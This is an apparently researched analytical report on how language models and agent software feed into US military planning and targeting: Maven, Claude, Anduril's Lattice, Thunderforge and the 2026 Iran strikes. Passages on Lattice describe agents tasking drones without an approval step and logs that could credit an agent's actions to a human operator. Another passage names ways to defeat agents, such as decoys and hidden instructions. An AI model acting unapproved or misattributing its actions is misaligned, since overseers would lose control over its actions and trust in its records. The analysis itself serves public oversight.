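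Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote in *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a paper for Scale, that LLMs had so far largely worked like "clever junior staffers", summarizing emails or drafting memos. They were arguing for more capable agents, so they had a reason to play down the older tools, but their description fits the available evidence better than Donovan's advertised path "from concept to combat". In their plan, an alert from a poor sensor would automatically send a better one to look, and commanders would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The first change would automate some of handoff 3. The second could affect many more handoffs, depending on which actions the agents could take without approval.

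### Claude's route through Palantir

Anthropic could use Palantir's classified platform instead of building its own. In November 2024, Palantir announced that the Claude 3 and 3.5 models were available in AIP, in a Palantir environment that already had level 6 accreditation and ran on Amazon's cloud. Amazon also supplied the service for running the models. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies have an advantage if they already know the government's contracting requirements. Anthropic could benefit from its partners' experience with those requirements.

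The announcement mentioned finding patterns in data, reviewing documents and helping officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations", but not targeting. Its example of success was an American insurer that used 78 agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. That is little evidence of how Claude would handle contradictory reports of an enemy brigade.

Claude later supplied the language-model functions of the Maven Smart System, according to CSIS, and news reports linked it to the war in Iran. The evidence connecting Claude to targeting is much stronger than the evidence for Donovan, but a link to Maven doesn't establish which tasks Claude performed.

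Donovan's basic chat normally leaves more work to people than a model inside Palantir's software does. In Donovan, a planner asks about a set of documents and gets text, and somebody normally has to enter any location or plan from that text into the targeting software. This takes time and can introduce copying errors, but the person has to read at least part of the answer. Inside Palantir's software, the model can work directly with the detections and unit positions that the staff already use, and an action tool can let it fill in the next form. This information may be more recent than the documents uploaded to Donovan, but an officer can pass on a mistake without having to retype it.

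A customer could narrow this difference by connecting Donovan to other systems, and Scale offered Defense Llama for use inside command-and-control platforms. How much work people have to do depends more on those connections than on whether the product began as a separate assistant.

Relying on one model inside Maven also made the Pentagon dependent on its supplier, which became a problem when the two sides fell out in 2026. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. CSIS quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying that he couldn't easily turn on other models because integrating one into classified systems takes a lot of work. The two accounts probably describe different stages. The switch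 can be quick once a second model is approved and running on the network, but in early 2026 the Pentagon had only one supplier in place.

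## What does Anduril's Lattice automate, and where do language models come in?

Lattice, a software platform from the California defense company Anduril, merges sensor reports into a shared map, sends instructions to sensors and vehicles, and passes data between them over unreliable networks. Most of this is sensor fusion and autonomy software. Other programs can also send instructions through Lattice, and one of them could be a language-model agent. Lattice could probably do most of its work without any language models. By contrast, the Pentagon found it hard to remove Claude from Maven because staffs had come to rely on Claude.

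### Entities, tasks and the mesh

Everything on the Lattice map is an entity, a data record that programs can fill in piece by piece. Anduril's *Entities overview* describes three main types. An asset is something friendly forces control, such as a radar or a drone. A track is something a sensor has detected that friendly forces don't control, such as an aircraft, a truck or a bird. A geo-entity is a shape on the map, such as an airfield. Each record identifies the software connection that created it, and most have an expiry time, so a track that no sensor refreshes eventually disappears.

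In Lattice, a task is an instruction, for example to investigate an area. Anduril's *Tasks overview* uses the word "agent" for anything that can accept a task, including a robot, a group of vehicles or a person. This section uses "asset" instead, because Anduril's term has nothing to do with language models. Each asset publishes a catalog of the tasks it can do, and Lattice sends it only those tasks. The asset then reports its progress, from receiving the task to finishing or failing.

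Lattice Mesh carries this information. Unmanned Airspace's *DoD CDAO awards production agreement to Anduril to deliver Edge Data Mesh* describes it as a decentralized network that prioritizes the most important data. Anduril designs its software to keep working when links fail. According to Anduril's *Principles*, its first surveillance towers ran computer vision and sensor fusion on board, without depending on a distant data center. A tower that loses its link to headquarters can therefore keep tracking a drone, but the map at headquarters will be out of date until the link returns.

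### One drone, from radar contact to interceptor

In a hypothetical example, a radar at an air base detects a small object 4 kilometers away, flying toward the base at 25 meters per second. It will arrive in less than three minutes. The radar's software publishes a track with a position and the label "unknown air vehicle".

A second radar then reports an object in nearly the same place. Lattice's fusion engine has to determine whether the two reports describe one object or two. A common method, which may differ from Anduril's, compares the gap between the reports with the sensors' expected errors. Suppose the first radar measures a distance of 4,000 meters with a typical error of 30 meters, and the second, after conversion to the same map position, gives 4,060 meters with an error of 60. The expected error in the difference is the square root of 30² + 60², or about 67 meters, so a gap of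 60 meters is consistent with a single object. The software gives the more precise radar four times as much weight and places the object at 4,012 meters, with an error of about 27 meters.

This takes a few lines of arithmetic, which the software can repeat with every sweep of the radar. The software may mistakenly merge two drones flying close together into one track, and the operator would then prepare for only one drone.

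The operator has done nothing so far. The next step is to point a camera at the track, using a Lattice task type called VisualId. According to Anduril's *Integrate an agent*, in most cases an operator assigns tasks in the Lattice interface by choosing an asset and a task, selecting the object or place, and pressing "Execute Task". A customer could also let software point the camera.

The camera turns, and a computer vision model labels the object as a drone. The operator looks at the picture and confirms or corrects the label. Small details of the display can affect this check. Lattice's list of labels with their own icons includes "possible person" and "possible car" but not "possible UAV" (drone), and a label must match the list exactly to get its icon. If a vision program labeled an uncertain detection "possible UAV", the map would show a generic aircraft symbol. The record would still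 say "possible", but an operator glancing at the map wouldn't see that.

Software can now compare the available interceptors by distance, speed and readiness, and propose one. The operator approves the choice, Lattice sends the task, and the interceptor's own software flies it to the drone. The approval step is an assumption based on normal US practice, because Anduril's public examples are mostly reconnaissance tasks.

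The operator may still want to call the interceptor back, perhaps because the camera now shows a police drone. If Lattice hasn't yet sent the task, it cancels the task immediately. Once the task is sent, Lattice can only forward the request to the interceptor, whose software may accept or reject it. The connection may also have failed without anyone noticing. Anduril warns developers that an asset can miss a task this way, and it could presumably miss a cancellation too. A regular "heartbeat" signal lets the asset detect the failure, but under one of Lattice's two connection methods the default interval is 30 seconds, in which this drone would fly 750 meters. Under the other, the heartbeat is off unless a developer turns it on. The supervisor needs a working connection to intervene, so human-on-the-loop supervision depends on settings like these.

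In this example, the operator acted three times before launch, by sending the camera, confirming the picture and approving the interceptor. That is manageable for one drone, but ten arriving together would require thirty actions in 160 seconds, about one every five seconds. DefenseScoop (2025) reported Anduril's claim that the Army's new counter-drone fire-control system, which uses Lattice, automates fire control and lets one operator "manage multiple threats simultaneously". An operator could hardly do that without giving up some of the three actions or approving several interceptors at once.

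Anduril has described a similar underwater sequence from a real exercise. In *Anduril Tracks Underwater Threats at US Navy Lanternfish Exercise* (2026), a company press release published by Seapower, a sonar detects an unmanned undersea vehicle and sends the track into Lattice. Seconds later, an operator sees the vehicle on a Navy screen and can act against it. The company says this happened repeatedly. The account supports the claim that Lattice can bring a contact to an operator quickly, but the operator still has to decide what to do about it.

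### Where language models come in

In December 2024, Anduril and OpenAI announced a partnership on defense against drones. They planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, so that the models could combine urgent information quickly and reduce human operators' workload. The announcement didn't include test results.

A language model would be a poor choice for matching the two radar reports, since ordinary arithmetic is faster and gives the same answer every time. It could be more useful for summarizing a crowded map for the operator. A summary might read, "Six drones are coming from the north. Four resemble the type used last Tuesday, and the other two have not been seen on camera." The operator would have less to read, but might miss a seventh drone that the summary left out.

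Anduril's *Building with Lattice* lists "generative AI synthesis of track pictures" among the services that developers might add, alongside language translation and the matching of tracks. These are only possibilities, so the list is weak evidence that anyone uses such a service. Lattice is also part of Thunderforge, a Pentagon planning project in which Anduril was to connect Scale AI's language models to its simulation software.

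Anduril claimed more broadly, in a press release reprinted by Joint Forces News as *Anduril Edge Data Mesh Production Agreement* (2024), that the mesh was already delivering data that "enables mission-relevant generative artificial intelligence (AI) solutions". That could mean an agent with live access to tracks, or just a chatbot at headquarters that receives reports through the network. In both cases the mesh supplies the data, and the language model can come from another developer.

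### What an agent could do through the task interface

A program with the right credentials can do much of what an operator does in the interface. Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks* gives developers sample code for creating a task, following its progress and requesting its cancellation. The program supplies a description, the coordinates and the asset to use, and Lattice sends the task to that asset.

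A programmer could offer this function to a language model as a tool, like the drone-image request in the earlier truck example, and the model's call would then move a real camera or drone. The sample code has no step in which a second person approves the task, so an agent built directly on it would carry out its requests without waiting for approval. A customer who wants an approval step has to add one, for instance in the program between the model and Lattice.

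The task catalog offers some protection. If a camera's catalog contains only VisualId, an agent can't order it to do anything else, even if its model goes wrong. But the catalog doesn't restrict who may request a task. An armed drone might list both surveillance and attack tasks, and the customer would then need a separate permission that lets an agent request surveillance but not an attack.

Companies other than Anduril can supply the agent. In December 2024 Anduril released a development kit that lets other firms write software for Lattice Mesh without asking its permission, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The first ten partners included Oracle and Textron. Thomas Keane, a senior vice president, said Anduril wanted to stop being "any form of bottleneck". The kit should bring more useful software to the network, but Anduril won't necessarily have examined every program that can publish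 a track. A false track from a badly written program could mislead an agent just as a false image description would. The armed forces would presumably still decide which programs may run on their own networks.

Lattice also records who created each task. Anduril's *CreateTask* describes a field for the author, which can be a human user or software, and another for the person on whose behalf the software acted. These fields could show whether an officer or an agent sent a drone to look at the wrong truck.

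However, the program that creates the task fills in the author field. In one of Anduril's code samples, a program creates a task and enters a human operator as the author, although the comment beside that line describes the author as the service creating the task. This is probably a careless mistake in the sample. But if a developer copied it into an agent, and Lattice didn't check the name against the program's credentials, the log would attribute the agent's decisions to an operator who may never have seen them.

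### Contracts and the Army's new command system

Several parts of the Pentagon have bought Lattice. In December 2024, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded Anduril a $100 million agreement to extend its mesh network across the services and combatant commands. The office initially committed $33 million, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Nabs $100 Million Contract From CDAO to Scale Mesh Network*.

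In March 2026, the Army combined more than 120 separate procurement actions for Anduril's products into one contract worth up to $20 billion over ten years. The U.S. Army (2026) specified that this was a maximum, not money it had committed. The contract also covers hardware, computing equipment and support, so even the maximum is a poor guide to spending on Lattice. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defense against drones, uses Lattice as the foundation of its command software, according to Unmanned Airspace.

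On June 22, 2026, the Army announced that it had chosen Anduril to lead the common data layer of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the program that is replacing the way Army units share information. This was probably the Army's most important decision for future agents. Anduril will combine Lattice with Foundry, Palantir's data platform, and with software from a smaller company, Raft. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* describes NGC2's four layers as transport, integration, data and applications. A language-model assistant would normally be an application, but it would get its information about friendly and enemy units from the data layer. If Army units share one data layer, a developer could build an agent once and offer it to many units.

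The Army plans to equip all eleven of its divisions within five years, but Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the Senate in May that he wanted to do it in two or three. Lockheed Martin, which had built a different data layer with the 25th Infantry Division, still leads that division's overall system.

The public evidence on how well NGC2 works is thin. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) refers to ten months of feedback from exercises with two divisions. In one exercise, Ivy Mass in May 2026, soldiers used the system across two large training areas in Colorado under cyber and electronic attack. These conditions are harder than those of a company demonstration, but the announcement gives no measurements, such as how often a position was out of date or how long the system took to recover from an attack. The Army scheduled a larger test, with one force fighting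 another, for July 2026.

The most specific published criticism is about security. Reuters (2025) reported in October on an Army memo that called an early prototype of NGC2, Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, "very high risk". The memo warned that the Army couldn't control which users saw which information, see what they were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated version, and Army officials said they had dealt with the problems. The Army's choice of Anduril eight months later suggests that it was satisfied, but its June announcement doesn't mention the memo or a new security test.

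These faults would be more serious with agents on the network. An agent working under an officer's permissions can read thousands of records in the time the officer needs to read one. Any failure to restrict the officer properly would also apply to the agent. Without a reliable log, nobody could tell what the agent had read or which assets it had moved.

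## What is Thunderforge, and has it improved planning?

Thunderforge is a Pentagon project that uses language-model agents to help large headquarters write war plans and test them in simulations. Two US commands have tried it since 2025. Scale AI advertises that planning teams work 36 percent faster with agents, but the test behind that figure doesn't seem to be public, and there is little other evidence that planning has become faster or better.

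The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced Thunderforge on March 5, 2025, and gave Scale AI a prototype contract to lead it. According to Scale's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Microsoft supplies language models, and Anduril connects Scale's language-model software to its own modeling and simulation tools. The first users were European Command and Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM), which was renamed Pacific Command in June 2026. The announcements did not disclose the contract's value (Defense One, 2025).

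### War plans and single strikes

DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reports that DIU listed three uses for the first version: developing campaigns, dividing resources across a theater, and strategic assessment. None of these means picking a particular target. A theater planner might decide which ports to use in a war, where to keep air-defense batteries, and how many missiles to ship in the first month. The staff in the earlier example, by contrast, had half an hour in total to deal with a suspected launcher.

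Theater planning is far slower. According to Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a full plan can take up to two years, and checking courses of action takes weeks or months. In a crisis, staffs adapt existing plans much faster than that. Scale sells software meant to speed up planning and may have picked the slowest cases, but Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) also describes officers spending hundreds of hours gathering data from old, incompatible computer systems. The data include which units are ready, when ships sail and how much weight a bridge can carry.

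Of the eleven handoffs, Thunderforge mainly concerns number 6, drafting and comparing courses of action, as J-5 does for larger plans. It can still affect a later strike. The armed drone in the earlier example was twelve minutes from the farm because somebody had already assigned it to that region, and a different theater plan might have left only the artillery. A theater staff has more time than a drone crew to find a mistake, but a mistake it misses can limit the choices in every later strike.

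### One draft plan, from criticism to simulation

*Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, an excerpt from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum republished by beSpacific, describes the basic design. Several agents work in parallel, examining a plan from the viewpoints of different military domains and flagging weaknesses that the human planners may have missed. Scale compares each agent to a digital staff officer. The finished system would also query the command's databases and run the Pentagon's simulations.

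Scale describes the software as having three layers. Planners type questions into the first, agents in the second call other programs and put the results into words, and the third contains the simulators. One of the first simulators Scale connected is SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It models operations from the seafloor to space, including cyber and electronic warfare, and runs faster than real time.

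Suppose planners want to reinforce an allied island. Two cargo ships, escorted by one destroyer, will carry fuel and air-defense batteries 2,400 nautical miles. At an assumed speed of 12.5 knots, the ships should arrive after eight days, and the fighter jets on the island have enough fuel for nine.

A logistics agent looks up both ships and finds that one can only make 10 knots until its engine is repaired. At that speed the voyage takes ten days, and the fighters would run out of fuel a day before the ships arrived. An intelligence agent finds reports of enemy submarines near the northern route, while an air agent finds nothing wrong. The software combines these findings into one list for the planners. They confirm the engine report with the ship's operator and move the departure two days earlier.

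They still have to choose between the northern route and a longer southern one. (Assume the new departure date leaves enough time for both.) One planner asks which route is safer if the enemy has four, six or eight submarines in the area. An agent turns this sentence into settings for the simulator. Two routes and three numbers of submarines make six cases, and at 500 runs each the simulator carries out 3,000 runs. These are invented results for the share of runs in which both ships arrive on time:

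| Enemy submarines | Northern route | Southern route |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 70% |
| 6 | 60% | 66% |
| 8 | 38% | 62% |

The northern route is better only if there are few submarines. This finding is more useful to a commander than a bare recommendation, because it shows that the intelligence section most needs to find out how many submarines there are. Scale's design also lets agents start further runs on their own with different settings, such as a second destroyer on the northern route. The planners then decide which options to take to the commander.

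With 500 runs, chance typically moves each percentage by about two points. More runs would reduce this variation, but they wouldn't correct a wrong assumption in the simulator, such as that submarines hear the ships from 20 miles away when the real distance is 40. They also wouldn't help if the agent had left the destroyer out when it translated the planner's question. The table would look just as convincing even though the simulator had run the wrong plan 3,000 times.

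Specialists called operations research/systems analysts usually set up these models and interpret the results. Scale wants ordinary planners to run simulations without them. That would free the specialists for harder problems, but it would also remove a check, since a specialist might well notice a missing destroyer. There is a good argument for accepting this in an emergency. Scale reports that staffs under pressure often drop detailed modeling first because it takes too long, and a quick simulation with a few visible assumptions is probably better than none.

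Simulation can also catch some of the language model's mistakes. Bryce Goodman, who leads Thunderforge for DIU, acknowledged that a model could write a persuasive plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simulator with a map should reject that route. It would be much less likely to reject an invented figure for the enemy's fuel supply, because the figure could be possible.

### Pacific Sentry and the project's status in 2026

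Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 annual exercise, Pacific Sentry. Headquarters staff and the command's components face a simulated enemy in the exercise, and success helps the components earn certification as ready for combat. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) that the staff had already used AI tools in one exercise and would now combine reasoning models with Thunderforge's agents, simulations and assessment of courses of action.

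Stephenson spoke before the second half began, so he had no results to give. The excerpt on beSpacific confirms that the command tested some of Thunderforge's capabilities in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, probably the same one, and describes the project as still in its early stages. No public account seems to compare the staff's plans with plans made without the agents. An exercise meant to train and certify people would not produce that comparison unless a second staff faced the same enemy.

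Scale's later descriptions are hard to reconcile. In January 2026 it reported that testing was under way at both commands. In one chapter it called planning agents a "nascent" capability, and in another it described agentic systems as mature technology ready for immediate use. Scale AI's *The Agentic Coalition* (2026), a July paper for NATO and European readers, refers to agentic systems "already working in U.S. combatant commands" but also to planning systems still in development and testing. Both can be true if staffs are using a prototype in exercises or for limited parts of their work. Neither description gives the number of users or names a plan the agents helped write.

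Thunderforge's contract status has apparently changed little. DIU intended to offer Thunderforge to other combatant commands if it met expectations. In August 2026, Scale AI's *US Public Sector* page still listed Thunderforge among its work for DIU and other Pentagon organizations, and promotional material from October mentions only the original two commands. Neither DIU nor Scale seems to have announced a production contract or a third command. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that Thunderforge has fallen short of expectations, because Scale estimates that a Pentagon pilot takes two years or more to become a permanent, separately funded program, and Thunderforge will not reach two years until March 2027.

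DIU and Scale also told Breaking Defense that the software would handle classified information at several levels. A newer sales page, Scale AI's *Scale for National Security & Homeland Defense*, lists approvals for Scale's products on secret and top-secret networks but doesn't specify whether they cover Thunderforge.

### Did planning teams really work 36 percent faster?

*Media Monitor* (2026), published by the website News Room America on October 6, gives the fullest version of the claim. According to the item, Breaking Defense reported that "a leading defense research organization" independently tested planning teams. The teams reportedly finished mission analysis 36 percent faster, and the quality of their output equaled or exceeded that of control groups. But the item mostly describes a new e-book from Scale. Defense One's website hosts the e-book's download page, Scale AI's *Test More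 Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, and lists Scale as the sponsor. Scale's sales page also gives the 36 percent figure, alongside an 80 percent reduction in "operator cognitive burden". Neither figure has a published method.

None of these pages names the research organization or states how many teams took part. There were control groups, but their size, experience and software are unknown. The pages also don't say who scored the work, what criteria they used, or which product the teams used. Thunderforge is the obvious candidate because the e-book promises results from it, but it could have been Donovan or another Scale tool.

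The strength of the evidence for a time saving depends heavily on the number of teams tested. For example, if two teams without agents take 8 and 12 hours, and two teams with agents take 5 and 7.8, the averages are 10 and 6.4 hours, a saving of 36 percent. But the two teams without agents differ from each other by more than the averages do, so the whole saving could have come from putting the more experienced officers in the group with agents. The same saving across forty randomly assigned teams would be much stronger evidence.

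The result also depends on what software the control teams used. Scale points out that staffs already use language models for planning documents. If the control teams worked by hand, the test may have measured a benefit that any chatbot would provide, and a system with several agents could add almost nothing to it.

"Equal or higher quality" could mean that experts read every product without knowing which teams had used agents, or that scorers checked for the required headings, which language models are good at supplying. A small test can easily miss a real difference in quality and make the products look equal. The most important errors may also be rare. If a team saved four hours on each of twenty analyses but overlooked a damaged port in one, the average quality score would hardly change.

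The headline also extends the result beyond mission analysis, the stage in which staffs work out what a higher command wants, which facts and limits apply, and what the force has to do. Staffs draft and simulate courses of action later, yet the download page advertises cutting "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". If mission analysis took 10 days of a 50-day planning process, shortening it by 36 percent would save 3.6 days, or about 7 percent of the total. Even "36 percent faster" is unclear. A ten-hour task would take 6.4 hours if the time fell by 36 percent, but about 7.4 hours if the rate of work rose by 36 percent.

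The test, at least as Scale advertises it, also doesn't cover what Scale considers most valuable about Thunderforge. DIU's original request included summaries and draft orders as well as automated wargaming. By January 2026, Scale was emphasizing the link between agents and simulators, and said Thunderforge was not mainly about completing planning documents faster. A faster mission analysis doesn't show that the simulations helped anyone choose a better plan.

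Some saving is plausible, because mission analysis involves reading long orders and extracting tasks and deadlines, which language models do quickly. But without a report on Scale's test, outsiders can't tell whether 36 percent is a typical result, a lucky one or the best of several, or whether it applies to a real theater staff. Small Wars Journal (2026) does describe the set-up of a different trial of mission analysis, in which two students who built agents on a Palantir platform competed with a staff of fourteen. Scale's January paper recommends that the Pentagon compare staffs that use agents with staffs that don't. Its July paper left "operational evidence" to later publications.

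### Scale's two designs

Scale's January paper proposes agents for planning and alerting, which it calls agentic planning and agentic alerting. Thunderforge is the prototype of the planning design. The full proposal goes well beyond the prototype, with agents that run thousands of simulations overnight and prepare responses to many possible enemy moves. Scale also imagines "living plans" that agents revise as new sensor data arrives, but acknowledges that agents can't do this yet. Such plans would create a problem that paper plans mostly avoid, because everyone involved would have to keep up with the changes. If the software changed a shipping route at noon, the port, the escort and the allied air force would all need to know.

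The alerting design, in which an alarm from a poor sensor automatically sends a better sensor to look, is closer to the find and fix steps of a strike. One agent watches the simple sensors and passes a location to a second agent that controls the cameras and drones. If several alarms arrive together, the agents give more bandwidth to the most threatening one and send only summaries of the rest. They could also predict a vehicle's path and point a camera further down the road. The agents would therefore do some of the sorting in handoff 1 as well as tasking sensors. Better warning would be useful to Pacific Command, whose commander, Admiral Samuel Paparo, hoped that AI could help detect whether a large Chinese exercise was cover for an attack, according to Defense One.

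Although Scale wants commanders on the loop, its July paper would limit agents acting alone in the near term to urgent but reversible actions, including moving sensors, ranking alerts and drafting courses of action. People would still approve operational orders and would have to explicitly authorize any attack. That limit is sensible, although moving a sensor is only partly reversible. A drone can return after ten minutes, but it will have missed any truck that left in the meantime. An enemy who understood the system could set off cheap sensors in one valley to draw the cameras away from another. Scale does list decoys, false data and instructions hidden in documents among the ways to defeat agents.

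The paper's best test evidence for alerting comes from a much simpler system, computer vision on security cameras around military sites, which the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tried in 2020. The models matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but were of little use at dawn and dusk. The center therefore advised that sites could halve their guards during the day and at night, but should keep all of them on at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather, and perhaps switch the software off then. Scale has published no comparable limits for its alerting agents, which would have to handle radar, intercepted signals and written reports as well as video.

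## What did language models do in the Maven Smart System in 2026?

Thunderforge's agents have so far worked on plans and exercises, but US forces used the Maven Smart System (MSS), which included language models, in war from the first day of the attack on Iran, February 28, 2026. The public evidence suggests that these models mostly searched and summarized text for the people choosing targets, and it doesn't establish that a language model picked any target. The best-documented work by agents during the war was in logistics, at US Transportation Command.

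### From a yellow box to a strike

Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment that Drew Cukor wanted a single digital map with AI in it, an idea that divided his team. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said that staffs had previously used eight or nine systems for the same work and moved detections between them by hand.

CSIS bases its description of the targeting screen on the Pentagon's public demonstrations. The table applies that description to the suspected launcher at the farm. CSIS doesn't explain what software handles the nomination and the order, so those two entries in the last column are inferences.

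| On the screen | What the user does | What does the work |
|---|---|---|
| A labeled detection | Checks the yellow box around the truck and confirms or corrects the label | Computer vision |
| Nomination | Selects the truck as a possible target | Probably ordinary workflow software |
| Ranked strike assets | Compares nearby aircraft, artillery and drones by time to strike, distance and fuel, then picks one | Ranking algorithm |
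| The order | Orders the strike | Probably ordinary workflow software |
| Follow-up imagery | Watches the result on drone or satellite video | Sensors supply the pictures, and a person can judge the damage |

None of these steps requires a language model, but a model could influence all of them, for example by summarizing the reports that lead the user to select the truck.

Computer vision also makes many mistakes. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with roughly 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then. But if 60 percent means 60 of every 100 labels are right, a user who confirmed 100 labels without checking them would pass on 40 errors.

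The ranking depends on which factors the software counts. Suppose artillery could hit the truck in 3 minutes, a fighter jet in 8 and an armed drone in 12. Artillery comes first if the software sorts by time. But the jet has fuel for only 15 more minutes and the drone for five hours, so the drone is the better choice if the staff want to wait until the truck leaves the village. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also lists munitions as a factor. None of the factors in these accounts concerns the school 300 meters away. According to CSIS, MSS can show civilian populations on its map, but they affect the ranking only if somebody has programmed the software to count them.

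### Threads, Agent Studio and Logic

CSIS also reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that names three language-model tools in MSS, all of which run through AIP. Maven Threads lets users analyze documents they upload, much as Donovan does. Maven Agent Studio offers assistants that can use an organization's own information and tools, so it comes closest to an agent in the strict sense. Maven Logic lets staff build, test and release functions that call a language model, without writing code.

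In the farm example, an analyst could upload forty reports on the valley to Threads and ask which mention rocket fire. A Logic function could extract the vehicle type, time and place from each report as it arrives. An Agent Studio assistant might then search those entries, find earlier detections of the truck and draft a request for another image. Its permissions would determine whether it could also send the request, as elsewhere in AIP.

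Another feature helps staffs decide which intelligence they may share with allies. It includes a library of disclosure policies that a language model can search. This work is clerical, but it can delay a joint operation for a long time.

Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), told Manson about a more ambitious use, in which language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. They can also take in thousands of detections from computer vision and find patterns over time. For example, a model might detect that a long truck visited the farm on three nights, each just before rockets came from the valley. If the vision software had mislabeled a milk truck each time, the model would have drawn the wrong conclusion from a real pattern.

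These descriptions cover what the tools can do. Nobody seems to have published how often staffs use each one, or for which handoffs.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence that MSS saves work comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the XVIII Airborne Corps. According to an assessment of the 2023–2024 exercises quoted by CSIS, the corps could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the Iraq cell had more than 2,000.

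A hundredfold reduction in staff would be remarkable even if the true figure were tenfold. But the Iraq cell worked in a real war, against an enemy who hid and with intelligence that nobody had prepared for an exercise. The corps also had networks, sensors and weapons that had improved over twenty years, which would have helped somewhat even without Maven. Finally, the comparison leaves out most of the work if 20 people sit at the screens while several hundred others maintain the data and check the target records.

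Scarlet Dragon is even weaker evidence that language models helped. The exercises mostly took place before Claude became available in AIP in November 2024. The corps had been trying Donovan since 2023, but the assessment attributes the gain to MSS. Most of that gain probably came from computer vision and from putting everything on one map.

The only public estimate of how much language models themselves speed up targeting comes from an anonymous NGA official in Manson's book, who said they make it five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. If the two gains multiply, a staff that once handled 10 targets a day could now handle 500. No published test supports either number, and the official's agency produced Maven's computer vision models. It is also unclear which part of targeting became faster. As with Scale's 36 percent, a large gain in one step may save little time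 overall.

### Targets in Iran

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of MSS. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before the system existed. However, the number of strikes in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how many targets staff have already prepared.

Defense officials also say that they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets within 96 hours (Terrill, Military Times). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026) puts the total after a month at 13,000. Taken at face value, these figures mean about 1,000 targets on the first day, 330 a day over the next three and a little over 400 a day for the rest of the month. A target list prepared before the war could explain the burst on the first day, but so could a large opening salvo of missiles.

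Software does different work for prepared and new targets. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, describe a list of prepared targets that the US compiled over decades. Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, maintains the list, and military lawyers scrutinize it. Reviewers would normally look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. MSS can help decide the order of attack on prepared targets and match weapons to them, but people chose these sites long ago. The sources say that AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, such as a launcher that has left its base. There seems to be no public breakdown of how many of the 13,000 belonged to each group.

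By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, had reportedly told Washington that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. O'Connor cites an Axios report based on unnamed sources for this. If the report is right, faster targeting had used up most of the list without ending the war. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory.

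Officials also say that MSS processes about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 people eight hours, so most of it reaches a person only as a search result, a summary or an alert, if at all. "Process" could mean that a language model summarizes each page, or only that software makes it searchable. Terrill gives the figure for intelligence and operational work in general, so it may cover far more than work on Iran.

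### What Claude contributed

The strongest claim, which The Decoder repeats from earlier reports, is that Claude, used within MSS, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting targets. According to Albergotti, Claude quickly scans and summarizes relevant documents, and MSS draws on the results.

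Albergotti's version seems most likely, because it comes from people familiar with the campaign and describes a task that language models do well. The larger claim may come from treating Claude as another name for Maven. An official who said "the AI" had suggested 1,000 targets could have meant the vision models, the ranking algorithm, or software that sorted the existing list. Cooper referred only to a "variety of advanced AI tools" and said people kept final authority over what to strike and when.

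There is less evidence about the Venezuela operation. US forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, although CSIS dates the capture to February. News reports linked Claude to the operation through a Palantir system that CSIS describes as unspecified, so it may not have been MSS. Albergotti cites Maduro as an example of a moving target that AI helps to find. Claude could have summarized reports on his movements, translated intercepted messages or helped with the flight plans, but public accounts don't seem to establish which of these it did.

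AI also contributed to at least one false alarm during the Iran war. In spring 2026, a report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The report was false, and somebody had used AI to produce it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The military began planning a response before it recognized the error. The error entered at handoff 1, reading incoming intelligence, but it can't be attributed to Maven or Claude without evidence of which software was involved.

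### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, which stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. A preliminary Pentagon assessment pointed to a US missile, according to WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that there were two Tomahawk cruise missiles.

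Iranian state media put the death toll at 168 children and 14 teachers, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. The most carefully documented count comes from Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in war. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The true number may be higher, because a count by name can miss unidentified victims.

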